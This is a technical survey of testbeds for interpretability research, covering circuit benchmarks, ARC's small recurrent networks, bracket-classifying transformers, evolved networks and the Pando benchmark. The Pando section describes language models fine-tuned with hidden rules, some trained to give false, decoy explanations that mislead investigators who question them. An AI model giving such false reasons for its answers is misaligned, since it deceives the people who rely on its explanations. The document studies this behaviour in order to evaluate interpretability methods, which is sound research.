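Two benchmarks from 2026 build on these networks. One of them, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026), trained a single model on many networks with known circuits, then used it to find circuits in networks it had not seen. Its median AUROC on 16 held-out cases was 0.946, and the middle half of the scores ran from 0.841 to 0.980. A variant that ignored how connections relate to each other scored 0.926, and a method adapted from graph learning that handles each network separately scored 0.950. With 16 cases and that much spread, these differences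 are too small to rank the three methods.

To enlarge the benchmark, Tan and colleagues applied strict interchange training to 30 more programs, but only 8 of the resulting networks passed their check. If complicated programs fail more often than simple ones, a series built this way will lose its hardest steps, and the remaining steps will contain programs that are unusually easy for networks to learn.

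Researchers who find a circuit also have to work out what its parts do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) labelled 163 components in 84 of the InterpBench circuits, each with one of five roles and a short description. They then gave language-model agents each circuit and some sample inputs and outputs. The agents observed each component, proposed a role for it and tested the proposal by intervening on its activations.

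| Model behind the agent | Correct role | Quality of description | Correct account of the whole task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The role scores are less impressive than they look. The published counts are consistent with every attention head having one of two roles and every MLP having one of the other three. If so, an agent that always guessed the most common role for each type of component would score 0.64, almost as high as Qwen's score. The scores for the whole task also need a baseline based only on the program's behaviour, because an agent can often guess what a small program does from a few examples. That may be why Gemini described the task correctly more often than the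 components.

The circuits are small, with about two components on average and ten at most. Khan and colleagues also tested a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in the language model Llama-3-8B, and the Claude agent correctly explained eight of the components. However, other researchers had already published that circuit, so the agent may have remembered part of the answer.

### AlgZoo and the second-largest number

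*AlgZoo*, released in January 2026 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on the theory of AI alignment, takes the opposite approach. Its networks come from ordinary training, with no circuit imposed on them, and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. In the family ARC has studied longest, each network reads a sequence of numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest, a task known as second argmax.

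Each network in the family is recurrent, which means that it reads one number at a time and updates a set of hidden neurons *h* with the same weights at each step:

new *h* = ReLU(*A* × old *h* + *B* × next number)

After the last number, a third set of weights converts *h* into one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. A network with *d* hidden neurons that reads sequences of *n* numbers has *d* + *d*² + *nd* parameters.

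With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller. ARC found weights that solve this case perfectly with two neurons, *p* and *q*, which start at zero:

new *p* = ReLU(−*p* + *q* + next number)

new *q* = ReLU(*p* − *q* − next number)

The score for the first position is *p* − *q*, and the score for the second is *q* − *p*. For the sequence 3, 5, after the first number *p* = 3 and *q* = 0. After the second, *p* = −3 + 0 + 5 = 2 and *q* = ReLU(3 − 0 − 5) = 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, which is correct. For the sequence 5, 3, *p* ends at 0 and *q* at 2, so the network picks the second position. For any two numbers, the scores are the second minus the first and the first minus the second.

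The trained version has 10 parameters and makes about one mistake in 13,000. Its score for the second position minus its score for the first is *a* times the first number minus *b* times the second, where *a* and *b* are positive and take different values in six regions of the possible inputs. In four regions, the relative sizes of *a* and *b* guarantee the right answer. In the other two, *a* and *b* would have to be equal to guarantee it, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network errs only when the two numbers are very close. The error rate calculated from this difference is one in 13,000, which nearly matches the measured rate.

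### Estimating accuracy from the weights

That calculation meets ARC's standard for an explanation, which is a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy, meaning one deduced from the network's structure. Running the network on a thousand sequences and assuming the rest are similar does not qualify.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between mechanistic and sampling estimators with a case where a rough argument puts a network's average output at 0, but checking 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs gives 1 every time. A mechanistic estimator can adjust its estimate only for the inputs it checked, so it answers 100/2ⁿ, whereas a sampling estimator would answer 1. If the output really is always 1, ARC expects there to be a structural reason, and the mechanistic estimator needs that reason to give the right answer.

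ARC then asks whether the estimate is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing. This is a hard test because sampling takes little computing. The 432-parameter network has an accuracy of 95.3%, and running it on 10,000 random sequences would measure that with a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. This takes about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Since an estimate for one network could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights to produce many variants and averaging the estimate's squared error over them.

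ARC calls its stricter test surprise accounting. The test adds up, in bits, every coincidence that the explanation takes from the weights without deriving it, plus any surprise that remains about the accuracy. For the 10-parameter network, ARC counted ten signs and four sizes (14 bits), four comparisons (4 bits), and two near-equalities of 1 part in 2¹¹ (22 bits), for a total of 40 bits. Full understanding requires a total no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match because training probably had to make *a* and *b* nearly equal.

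ARC was interested in such estimates before AlgZoo. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) set out to estimate the accuracy of a model trained to output the largest of several whole numbers.

### What changed between 32 and 432 parameters

ARC more or less fully understands the next network, which has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Even at this size, checking every region separately was too clumsy, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat many regions together. Their estimate roughly matched the result from sampling. They also used what they had learned to hand-build a version that is right 99.99% of the time.

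The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers. Each time a neuron updates, its ReLU either passes a value on or outputs zero, and each combination of these outcomes can correspond to a different region of the input space.

| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers read | ReLU outcomes per sequence | Possible combinations, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 4,096 |
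| 432 | 16 | 10 | 160 | about 10⁴⁸ |

Most combinations never occur, as the six regions of the smallest network show, but the number still grows too fast to check them one at a time. Checking each region separately would also fail surprise accounting, because the checks would soon add up to more bits than the weights hold. Even at 32 bits each, 432 weights hold fewer than 14,000 bits.

ARC therefore looked for features and found that neuron 2 stores roughly the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 stores how much the latest number raised the maximum. After the sequence 1, 4, 2, 6, neuron 2 would hold 4 and neuron 4 would hold 2. Three other neurons compute similar quantities, two of which involve the maximum with one earlier number left out.

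Leave-one-out maxima are enough to solve the task. If leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest, and the new maximum is the second-largest. In the example, leaving out 6 lowers the maximum to 4, while leaving out any other number does not change it. ARC hand-built a 22-neuron network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time.

The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't be a copy of the hand-built one. ARC could interpret five of them because they have few strong connections. Most of the other 11 are densely connected, and ARC has not matched them to anything in the hand-built version. The descriptions of the five are also approximations, and the errors grow as one neuron feeds into another. ARC can explain well how a network could do the task, and partly how this one does, but neither explanation yields the 95.3% figure.

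### Attempts to explain the larger network

ARC set the 432-parameter network as an open challenge, and at least two readers attempted it. One found that four of the neurons closely follow a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation in these neurons' input from the previous step, though closer to 95% in some subsets. The reader fitted the formula to recorded activations, could only partly derive it from the weights, and described the result as far from complete by ARC's standard.

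The other, Martin Keane, got further. Keane sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", and found that the hidden state follows a spiral over time, which the output weights convert into a position. The network behaves differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. For each pair of positions, Keane recorded which neurons are active at each step. With that pattern fixed, the remaining steps reduce to a single linear calculation.

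Keane set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, which raised the network's accuracy to 100%. The network's mistakes on normal sequences must therefore depend on the eight smaller numbers, which Keane's explanation leaves out. The explanation accounts well for how the network gets the answer right, but estimating accuracy requires predicting how often the network gets it wrong. Keane also relied on observed activity patterns, whereas ARC's standard would require deducing them from the weights. So neither reader's explanation meets the standard, although both contain real findings about the network.

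ARC's later work succeeded on a different kind of network, one with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the averages of the activations, how they vary together and how far they depart from a bell curve. For networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, its squared error was around 1,000 times lower than sampling's with the same computing budget. With four layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower, but with eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

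These results do not cover the 432-parameter network, for three reasons. It is only 16 neurons wide, while the method relies on large width. It was trained, and Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem. It also reuses the same weights at all ten steps, and ARC's *Competing with sampling* had predicted that such reuse would make even random recurrent networks much harder than random layered ones. A later overview of ARC's research, by one of its members, acknowledges that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of learned structure, and says that continued failure on such examples would be "a huge red flag".

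### One dataset, two algorithms

Second argmax has only one correct answer for each input, but some other tasks allow a network to learn either of two different rules. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) studies small transformers that classify bracket sequences as correctly or incorrectly formed. The training data leaves out every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as ))((, so two rules fit all the examples. The nested rule requires every bracket to close properly, while the equal-count rule requires only as many closing brackets as opening ones.

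The sequences left out of training can be used to tell which rule a network has learned, since a network that learned the nesting rule rejects them and one that learned the equal-count rule accepts them. Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on the same data, varying only the random seed and the order of the examples. Most learned the equal-count rule and some learned the nesting rule, and the average accuracy on the omitted sequences was 0.31. An experimenter who assumed that every network had learned the nesting rule would have marked a correct analysis of most of them as wrong.

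Wang and Murfet also wanted to control which rule the networks learned. In theory, when two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the lower local learning coefficient is more probable, because its weights don't have to be as exact. They measured how each training example affects the coefficient of each solution, then added more of the examples that should make the rule they wanted more probable.

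The first set consisted of "almost nested" sequences, such as `()))`, which are correct apart from two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject these sequences, so they don't directly favor either rule. As predicted, they raised the coefficient for nested networks and hardly changed it for equal-count ones. All 100 networks retrained on this data learned to count.

The second set was meant to raise the coefficient for equal-count networks. Instead, it lowered the coefficient for both kinds, but more for nested ones, so the balance still shifted as intended. Average accuracy on the omitted sequences rose to 0.50. The theory therefore correctly predicted the direction of the shift in both cases, but the reason for it in only one.

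This sensitivity is a problem when the data changes from step to step of a series. Longer or more deeply nested sequences could change the share of networks that learn each rule, and an interpretability method might then appear to fail because the algorithm had changed. To guard against this, researchers can test every network on inputs where the candidate rules disagree and group the networks by the result. But this test can't distinguish two algorithms that always give the same output. Distinguishing them requires interventions inside the network, or strict interchange training to impose one of the algorithms from the start.

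### Partial or full understanding

These testbeds have very different criteria for success. In Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly contest with small networks, entrants must submit a notebook that explains the algorithm with clear plots. InterpBench tests whether a method can identify which connections belong to the circuit. ARC looks for a numerical estimate that competes with one from sampling.

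The argument for ARC's criterion is strongest for rare failures. In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it once by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ trials. Someone who knew the events were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million trials in total, and multiply the results. Wu and colleagues have shown a modest version of this advantage on random networks. Using about as much computing as 5,695 samples, their method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with an error below 30%. A partial explanation that leaves out the inputs behind the mistakes, as Keane's does, gives no assurance about rare failures.

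A wrong explanation is also more likely to convince a reader than to score well on a numerical measure. For example, a notebook describing how a transformer tracks the nesting of brackets would agree with every training example, even if the network only counts brackets.

However, passing ARC's test may not help anyone understand the network. ARC expects that a full explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard for people to understand, and it describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not interpretability. Partial understanding can still be useful. By understanding only some of the trained network's features, ARC could design a more accurate network. Someone who wants to know whether a model uses a forbidden input needs to understand the relevant part of the circuit, but may not need an estimate of the model's accuracy.

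Full understanding is also a poor measure for comparing methods at present. If every method passes at 32 parameters and fails at 432, the results can't show which one is better or how quickly each gets worse. A series of networks between these sizes could increase the number of neurons and the length of the sequence separately. For example, six neurons and four numbers give 66 parameters, and eight neurons and five numbers give 112. At each step, the experimenter could record how many neurons a method explains, whether the explanation predicts the effect of interventions on new inputs, and how closely it estimates the network's true error rate. The first two scores would still distinguish between methods after all of them had failed on the third.

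## Networks grown by mutation and selection

Each testbed so far has had a fixed architecture, with weights set by training or by a compiler. Evolution can change the architecture too. The experimenter starts with a population of small networks, copies the successful ones with random changes, and repeats this for many generations. Success may mean a high score on a task or, in a simulated ecology, surviving long enough to reproduce.

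One widely used algorithm of this type is NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002. It begins with minimal networks. A mutation can change a weight, add a connection, or split a connection by inserting a new neuron. Suppose neuron A feeds neuron B with a weight of 0.8. After a split, A might feed the new neuron with a weight of 1, and the new neuron might feed B with a weight of 0.8. If the new neuron passes its input on unchanged, the network behaves exactly as before. Later mutations may put the neuron to use, or it may continue to pass its input on unchanged.

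Evolved networks appeal to interpretability researchers because nobody chooses their structure and because they have an ancestry. An experimenter who saves the genomes can rebuild every ancestor of the final network and try a method on the versions just before and just after a new ability appeared. These ancestors are not independent, though, because each inherits most of its structure from the one before. A whole evolutionary run therefore counts as one network per step when the experimenter works out how many networks are needed.

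The main drawback is the lack of ground truth. The experimenter knows the environment and the mutations, but not the algorithm the network ended up with. Evolved networks can also accumulate useless parts, known as bloat, which make them look more complex than they are.

### Polyworld and random drift

Larry Yaeger's Polyworld, introduced in 1994, is a simulated world whose agents look for food, mate and fight, each under the control of its own neural network. In its standard mode it has no score, and agents pass on their genes only if they live long enough to mate. Williams (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior*, describes how Yaeger and others tracked the complexity of these networks over time. They used the formula

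complexity = [*H*(all neurons) − Σ *H*(one neuron, given all the others)] / *n*

where *H* is uncertainty in bits and *n* is the number of neurons. Three on-off neurons that fire independently and at random score 0. If all three always copy each other, they score 1/3. If the number of active neurons is always even but otherwise random, they score 2/3, because the state of each neuron depends on the other two together.

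In 2008 Yaeger and colleagues compared ten ordinary runs with ten "passive" ones. In a passive run, births and deaths happened at the same times as in the matching ordinary run, but the program chose at random which agents reproduced and which died. In the ordinary runs, complexity rose faster at first, as agents adapted to their world, and then levelled off. In the passive runs it kept rising, passed the level of the ordinary runs at around step 7,000, and was still higher when the runs ended at step 30,000, although the passive agents never learned to behave usefully. In other runs, the program selected agents for complexity itself. These agents reached far higher values but typically turned in tight circles and ignored food and mates.

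A network's measured complexity can grow over generations without its behaviour improving. Yaeger and colleagues' explanation is that selection preserves a solution once it is good enough, while unselected genomes drift towards a random mix of genes, which happens to produce more complex activity. A series of evolved networks therefore needs a passive run as a control, and the number of generations is a poor complexity variable. The difficulty of the environment may be a better one. When Williams ran Polyworld in increasingly difficult environments, complexity and several other properties of the networks increased.

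### Information that the sensors do not supply

Polyworld's measure doesn't show whether a network's activity has anything to do with the world around it. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed a measure that does:

*R* = *I*(*E* : *M* | *S*)

Here *E* is the state of the environment, *M* is the state of the network's internal and output neurons, and *S* is the state of its sensors. *R* is the number of bits that someone who already knows *S* would learn about *E* from *M*. A camera has an *R* of zero because its internal state depends entirely on what its sensor receives.

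Suppose an agent has to remember whether a falling block is large or small, with both equally likely. If its sensors are currently blank and its memory is always right, *R* is 1 bit. If its sensors are blank and its memory is right only 90% of the time, *R* is 0.53 bits. If its sensors show the block's size, *R* is zero however good the memory is. An agent with a perfect memory whose sensors show the size half the time therefore has an average *R* of 0.5 bits.

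Marstaller and colleagues evolved agents for a task of this kind. Blocks fall diagonally through a 20-by-20 grid, and the agent moves along the bottom row to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. It has four upward-looking sensors with a gap in the middle, so a single reading often fits either size, and no single reading gives the direction of movement. A block can start in 80 ways (20 positions, two sizes and two directions), and an agent's fitness is the share of these it handles correctly. The team ran evolution 200 times for each of two kinds of 16-neuron network, with 100 agents per generation for 10,000 generations. They then traced each run's best agent back to its random ancestor and measured *R* along that line of descent.

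Both fitness and *R* rose over the generations. In networks built from logic gates, the two had a correlation of 0.55 across the 200 final agents, and 18 runs reached a perfect score. In more conventional neural networks, the best agent got 77 of the 80 cases right, but the correlation was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Marstaller and colleagues suggest that conventional networks form memories less easily. The measurement may also be partly responsible, because activations vary continuously but the calculation recorded only whether each was above or below zero. The team argues that this introduces no bias, yet merging states can never raise *R* and may lower it.

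The measure is useful for testing interpretability methods because it can be calculated for one neuron and one property of the world, such as whether the block is to the left or the right. The results could be used to check some of what a probe or an SAE finds. But *R*, like a probe, detects information whether or not the network uses it. It also misses anything the network computes from its current input alone. *R* is zero for a network without memory, however elaborate its features are, because the network's internal state adds nothing to what the sensors already supply.

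### Lesion tests on evolved agents

Removing a neuron and observing what changes tests more directly whether the network uses it. In the 2000s, Alon Keinan, Eytan Ruppin and colleagues used evolved agents to develop and test such lesion methods, because researchers can remove any combination of neurons from a simulated network, which is rarely possible in an animal.

Testing neurons in combination matters because networks often contain backups. Suppose an agent finds food as long as either neuron A or neuron B is working, while neuron C does nothing. Removing one neuron at a time makes all three look useless. Keinan and Ruppin's group therefore used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. Each neuron's credit is the average improvement it brings when the neurons are added back in every possible order. In this example, A and B each get half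 the credit and C gets none.

A network with 10 neurons has 1,024 possible combinations of working and removed neurons, so an experimenter can easily test them all. For larger networks, the experimenter has to estimate the Shapley value from a sample of the orders in which neurons can be removed.

### The same picture from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent comparison of evolved and trained networks. Its evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. A version of NEAT then mutated the networks that drew the chosen images. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces a picture. Plotting a neuron's activity across all pixels also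 produces a picture, which shows everything that neuron does.

Kumar and colleagues converted three Picbreeder networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, into standard layered networks that perform the same computation. For each one, they trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to draw the same image. The two networks in each pair drew practically identical pictures but were very different inside. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The neurons of the trained skull network showed patchy, irregular patterns, which became symmetrical only at the output.

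Changing one weight at a time gave similar results. In the evolved networks, one change could open the skull's mouth, make it wink or swing the apple's stem. In the trained networks, a change usually distorted the whole image. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network uses several disconnected mechanisms for one regularity, such as symmetry, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other.

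Features need not line up with single neurons, so a tidy representation could look untidy when viewed neuron by neuron. The team therefore plotted the principal directions of each layer instead, but the trained skull network looked only slightly more orderly. Changing weights along random directions still distorted the trained network's image, while the evolved skull remained coherent. The evolved solution fits into the same layers, so lack of space can't explain the difference either.

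The evidence covers only three images, and the differences were judged largely by eye. Kumar and colleagues chose which weight changes to display, though they published the full set. Each network draws only one picture, and they leave open whether training on many skulls would produce a more unified representation. Their evidence about language models is behavioural. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese. This fits the idea that it used separate mechanisms for the same sum, but it doesn't show what happened inside the model, and GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake.

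### Is evolution responsible for the tidiness?

Mutation and selection alone do not seem to produce tidy networks. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks that reproduced fixed target images from Picbreeder. These networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar's team therefore suspects that the important factor was Picbreeder's open-ended search, in which people chose whatever looked interesting, with no final goal. But Picbreeder's visitors may also have favoured symmetrical images, which would select for networks that produce symmetry easily.

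*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the human visitors with AI models that can interpret images. One of the resulting skull networks mostly kept drawing skulls when its weights changed, unlike the trained network, but it had no neat controls for the eyes or mouth. Open-ended search without human taste may therefore produce some of this structure, although the evidence comes from a single network.

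Gradient descent can also produce some of this structure. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring pattern of a Picbreeder network, reset its weights and retrained it. Many of its neurons became symmetrical, though the result was fragile. They also trained dense networks and repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer. This shrank one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its remaining features more regular. Three standard pruning methods did not make features more regular in networks of the same size, and the best results appeared only at particular depths.

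To compare networks, Do and colleagues change each nonzero weight slightly and use an image-reading AI model to check whether the picture still shows the same object. The score is the share of weights that pass. This is less subjective than looking at a few examples, but weights that do nothing also pass, so bloating a network with them would raise its score. A better version would count only weights that visibly change the picture while leaving the object recognisable.

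In November 2026, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues reported a more general way to get regular representations from gradient descent in *Are UFOs Real?*, which shares two authors with the original study. They train a second network to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations, and penalise the main network when its activations are hard to reconstruct. A network trained this way to draw the butterfly had visibly more regular neurons. With the same method, a transformer learning division modulo 97 reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps, comparing medians over eight runs. Evolution is therefore probably not necessary for regular representations, although the Picbreeder networks remain the clearest examples.

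The most useful feature of these networks for testing interpretability methods is that they come in pairs with the same output. An investigator who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell the two networks apart, so a behaviour-only baseline performs at chance. An experimenter could give a method both networks and check whether it detects the shared symmetry only in the network that has it. Networks between the two extremes, such as those trained with different strengths of Sheppard's penalty, could form a graded series.

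### Large simulated ecosystems

The Picbreeder networks are tiny, and people guided their evolution. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents without a score or human selection. Each agent has a network of 10,000 to 25,000 parameters and must find water, energy and biomass to survive and reproduce. Agents with a compass evolved to travel inland for food and return to the water. In a beach environment, this behavior evolved in all four runs in each of the three largest worlds, but in only two of four in the smallest.

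Bejjani and colleagues reported results on population size, food supply, movement and attacks, but did not analyse the agents' networks. In *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, the Kempner Institute's account of the work, John (2026) suggests that such agents could eventually become "virtual lab rats" for scientists to probe.

These networks would have some advantages as testbeds. Mutation changes their weights but cannot add neurons, so the networks can't grow. The researchers can also change the sensors or the terrain to make the task harder. But the agents have no memory, so Marstaller's *R* would be zero for all of them, including those that make long trips inland. Repeating a run with the same random seed also doesn't reliably give the same result, because some GPU operations vary. Anyone studying the ancestry would have to save the genomes during the run.

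### 467 neurons or 52

In 2026 an independent developer posted a preliminary result from a system based on NEAT. After about 2,000 generations in an unchanging environment, the agents' networks had about 52 internal nodes. When the environment mutated along with the agents, the networks grew to about 467 nodes. Both groups appeared to follow the same strategy of secreting, waiting and moving. If they did, a behavioural test would not reveal the ninefold difference in network size.

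The developer reported results from one random seed. Running it again gave the same numbers, which shows only that the program is repeatable. The developer describes the larger networks as 38 times more complex, which does not match the node counts. The post mentions two papers accepted at GECCO 2026, a conference on evolutionary computation, but the developer presents the node counts as a more recent observation and can't yet explain them.

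The most likely explanation is bloat. The developer says one of NEAT's creators suggested this after seeing an earlier version. The developer's main reply is a set of control runs in which the code for changing the environment was active but the environment stayed the same, and these networks remained small. The controls are good evidence that the changing environment caused the growth, but they don't show that the extra nodes do anything. A neuron that helped in one environment might remain after that environment has gone. A changing environment might also weaken selection and allow more drift, as in Polyworld's passive runs.

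A neuron that merely passes its input on has no effect on behaviour, so selection will not remove it unless larger networks are penalised. NEAT can therefore keep useless structure, although its developer also argues that NEAT should eliminate it because additions survive only if they bring an advantage. Mutation can favour growth too. In the experiments by Marstaller and colleagues, each new genome had a 5% chance of duplicating a stretch of 256 to 512 positions and a 2% chance of losing one. Without selection, a genome would gain about 12 positions per generation on average and grow from 5,000 to the maximum of 20,000 in around 1,300 generations.

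A removal test could settle the question. The experimenter would disable the extra nodes, individually and in groups, and measure how well the agents survive and reproduce. Testing groups is essential because removing one node at a time can miss backups, as in the example of neurons A and B. Holding disabled nodes at their average activations is safer than setting them to zero, as with the InterpBench circuits. The test should cover the current environment and saved copies of earlier ones, and use networks from several independent runs.

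If removing about 400 nodes has no effect in any of these environments, those nodes are bloat. If removing them harms performance only in earlier environments, they store responses to conditions that the behavioural comparison did not cover. If removing them harms performance in the current environment, the networks need at least some of the extra nodes, and the next step would be to compare the two groups' behaviour in more detail.

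Even a bloated network could be a useful testbed. The removal test would identify many nodes that do nothing, and the experimenter could then check whether an interpretability method wrongly assigns them a role.

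## Language models given hidden rules of increasing depth

Most networks in the earlier series perform one small task. A language model can do thousands of things before the experiment starts, so nobody can list everything it contains. But an experimenter can add one rule by fine-tuning and test whether an interpretability method finds it. *Pando*, which Ziqian Zhong and four colleagues released in April 2026, does this for rules of four depths and is the most complete example of such a series in language models.

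### How the models acquire a rule

In the car-purchase scenario, each input describes a car using ten fields, and the model answers yes or no to whether to buy it. Five fields have two possible values each: brand (Toyota or BMW), colour, drivetrain, interior and condition. The other five are numbers: year, horsepower, miles per gallon, seats and price.

To make a rule of depth *d*, the team picks *d* fields at random and builds a tree in which every path from top to bottom tests each field once. Tests on numeric fields split the range near its middle. Each path ends in a leaf with a random answer, provided that between 40% and 60% of cars get a yes.

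The team then fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, on 100,000 cars labelled according to the rule. The training descriptions came from about 1,000 templates, and the test used wording found in none of them, so a model could not succeed by memorising phrases. The team kept a model only if its answers matched its rule on more than 95% of new cases. Roughly one in ten failed, and the team retrained these with a new random seed.

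The models also differ in how they explain their answers. Some learned to follow each answer with the true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off". Others learned to follow the right answer with a false reason, taken from a second tree that uses entirely different fields. The rest learned to answer without giving a reason. There are 720 models in total, 20 for each combination of depth, type of explanation and scenario (the other two scenarios are choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy).

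### A depth-2 rule worked by hand

Suppose the random draw picks drivetrain and price and produces this invented rule:

| Drivetrain | Price | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| All-wheel | Up to $50,000 | Yes |
| All-wheel | Above $50,000 | No |
| Front-wheel | Up to $56,000 | No |
| Front-wheel | Above $56,000 | Yes |

Prices are spread evenly from $5,000 to $100,000, so about 47% of cars get a yes, which meets the condition. A $37,000 car gets a yes with all-wheel drive and a no with front-wheel drive. Neither price nor drivetrain alone predicts the answer well, since about half of the cars with each drivetrain get a yes.

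Many depth-2 rules are easier than the example above because a single field decides the answer, which makes them equivalent to depth-1 rules. When the tests split the cars near the middle, the balance condition requires two yes leaves out of four, and there are six ways to place them. In two of the six, the answer depends only on the first field. In two more, it depends only on the second, provided that its threshold is the same in both branches. The last two, which include the example, always depend on both fields.

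### The test and its baseline

An investigating agent sees ten random cars with the fine-tuned model's answers, plus one interpretability method's output on the same ten. GPT-5.1 turns this into a rule in plain English. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to 90 more cars, and the score is the share of them on which its answer matches the fine-tuned model's. The baseline agent gets no method output, but everything else, including the instructions, is the same.

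At depth 1, the baseline scores 94.4%, so the logit lens's score of 94.6% is only 0.2 percentage points better. Ten cars can be labelled yes or no in 1,024 ways, but single tests on the wrong fields can produce fewer than 100 of these patterns, so the chance that at least one wrong single-field rule fits all ten answers is below 10%. At depth 2, trees on pairs of numeric fields alone offer roughly 13,000 combinations of fields, thresholds and answers, so around a dozen wrong trees should fit by chance.

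An investigator can also ask the model why it gave an answer. In *Pando*, an agent does this by starting the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue for ten tokens. This raised average accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8% for models with truthful explanations, higher than with any method that examined their internals. But it lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.1% for models with false explanations, and the agent named the decoy fields more often than chance.

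If a model would reveal its rule when asked, an interpretability method that appears to uncover the rule may add nothing. *Pando* calls this problem the elicitation confounder. To address it, the team controls how much the model reveals and compares every method with a baseline that has the same examples.

### A limit on what looking inside can add

The paper also proves a bound. Let *D* be the examples, *V* the model's own explanation, *W* the method's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's answer to it. For the best possible predictors,

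0 ≤ (accuracy with *W*) − (accuracy without *W*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Here *I* is the information that *W* adds about the answer once *D*, *V* and *X* are known. It is measured in nats, and one bit is 0.69 nats.

The lower limit holds because a predictor can always ignore *W*. For the upper limit, suppose a predictor assigns probability *p* to yes. Its best guess is the more likely answer, which is right with probability ½ + |*p* − ½|. Adding *W* as an input changes *p*, and accuracy cannot rise by more than the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality then limits the average change in terms of *I*.

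If a method's output only repeats what the examples and the explanation contain, *I* is zero and the method cannot help an ideal predictor. With 0.02 nats of new information per case, the gain is at most 10 points. This limit rules out little, because a gain of 6.5 points requires only about 0.012 bits per case. A method can also supply a lot of information that an agent does not use.

GPT-5.1 isn't an ideal predictor, so a method could help it without supplying new information, by pointing it to a pattern it had missed in the examples. Another of *Pando*'s baselines gives a rough idea of how much room there is for this. The baseline program generates 200,000 random trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples and takes a vote among the rest. Without using the model's internals, it averaged 77.1% on the models with no explanations, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.1 alone. However,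 the program has the advantage of being designed for rules that are trees.

### Relevance patching

The best method in *Pando* is relevance patching, or RelP. It grew out of activation patching, which swaps in one component's activation from another input, as interchange interventions do, and measures the change in the output. This tests the component's effect directly, but every component needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

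estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × gradient

The gradient describes the response to a tiny change, so the estimate can be badly wrong for a large one. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it. In practice, the coefficient is calculated as a gradient with certain quantities held constant, such as the attention weights and the scaling factor in normalisation layers.

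An invented example shows how attribution patching and RelP differ. Many language models use an activation function that multiplies its input *x* by Φ(*x*), a number between 0 and 1 that grows with *x*. At *x* = −0.75 the function's curve is flat, so the gradient is 0. Suppose the other input would raise *x* by 2.75, to 2. The function's output would rise by 2.12, from −0.17 to 1.95, but attribution patching predicts a change of 2.75 × 0 = 0. RelP holds Φ at its current value of 0.227 and predicts 2.75 × 0.227 = 0.62, which is still too small but closer to the true change.

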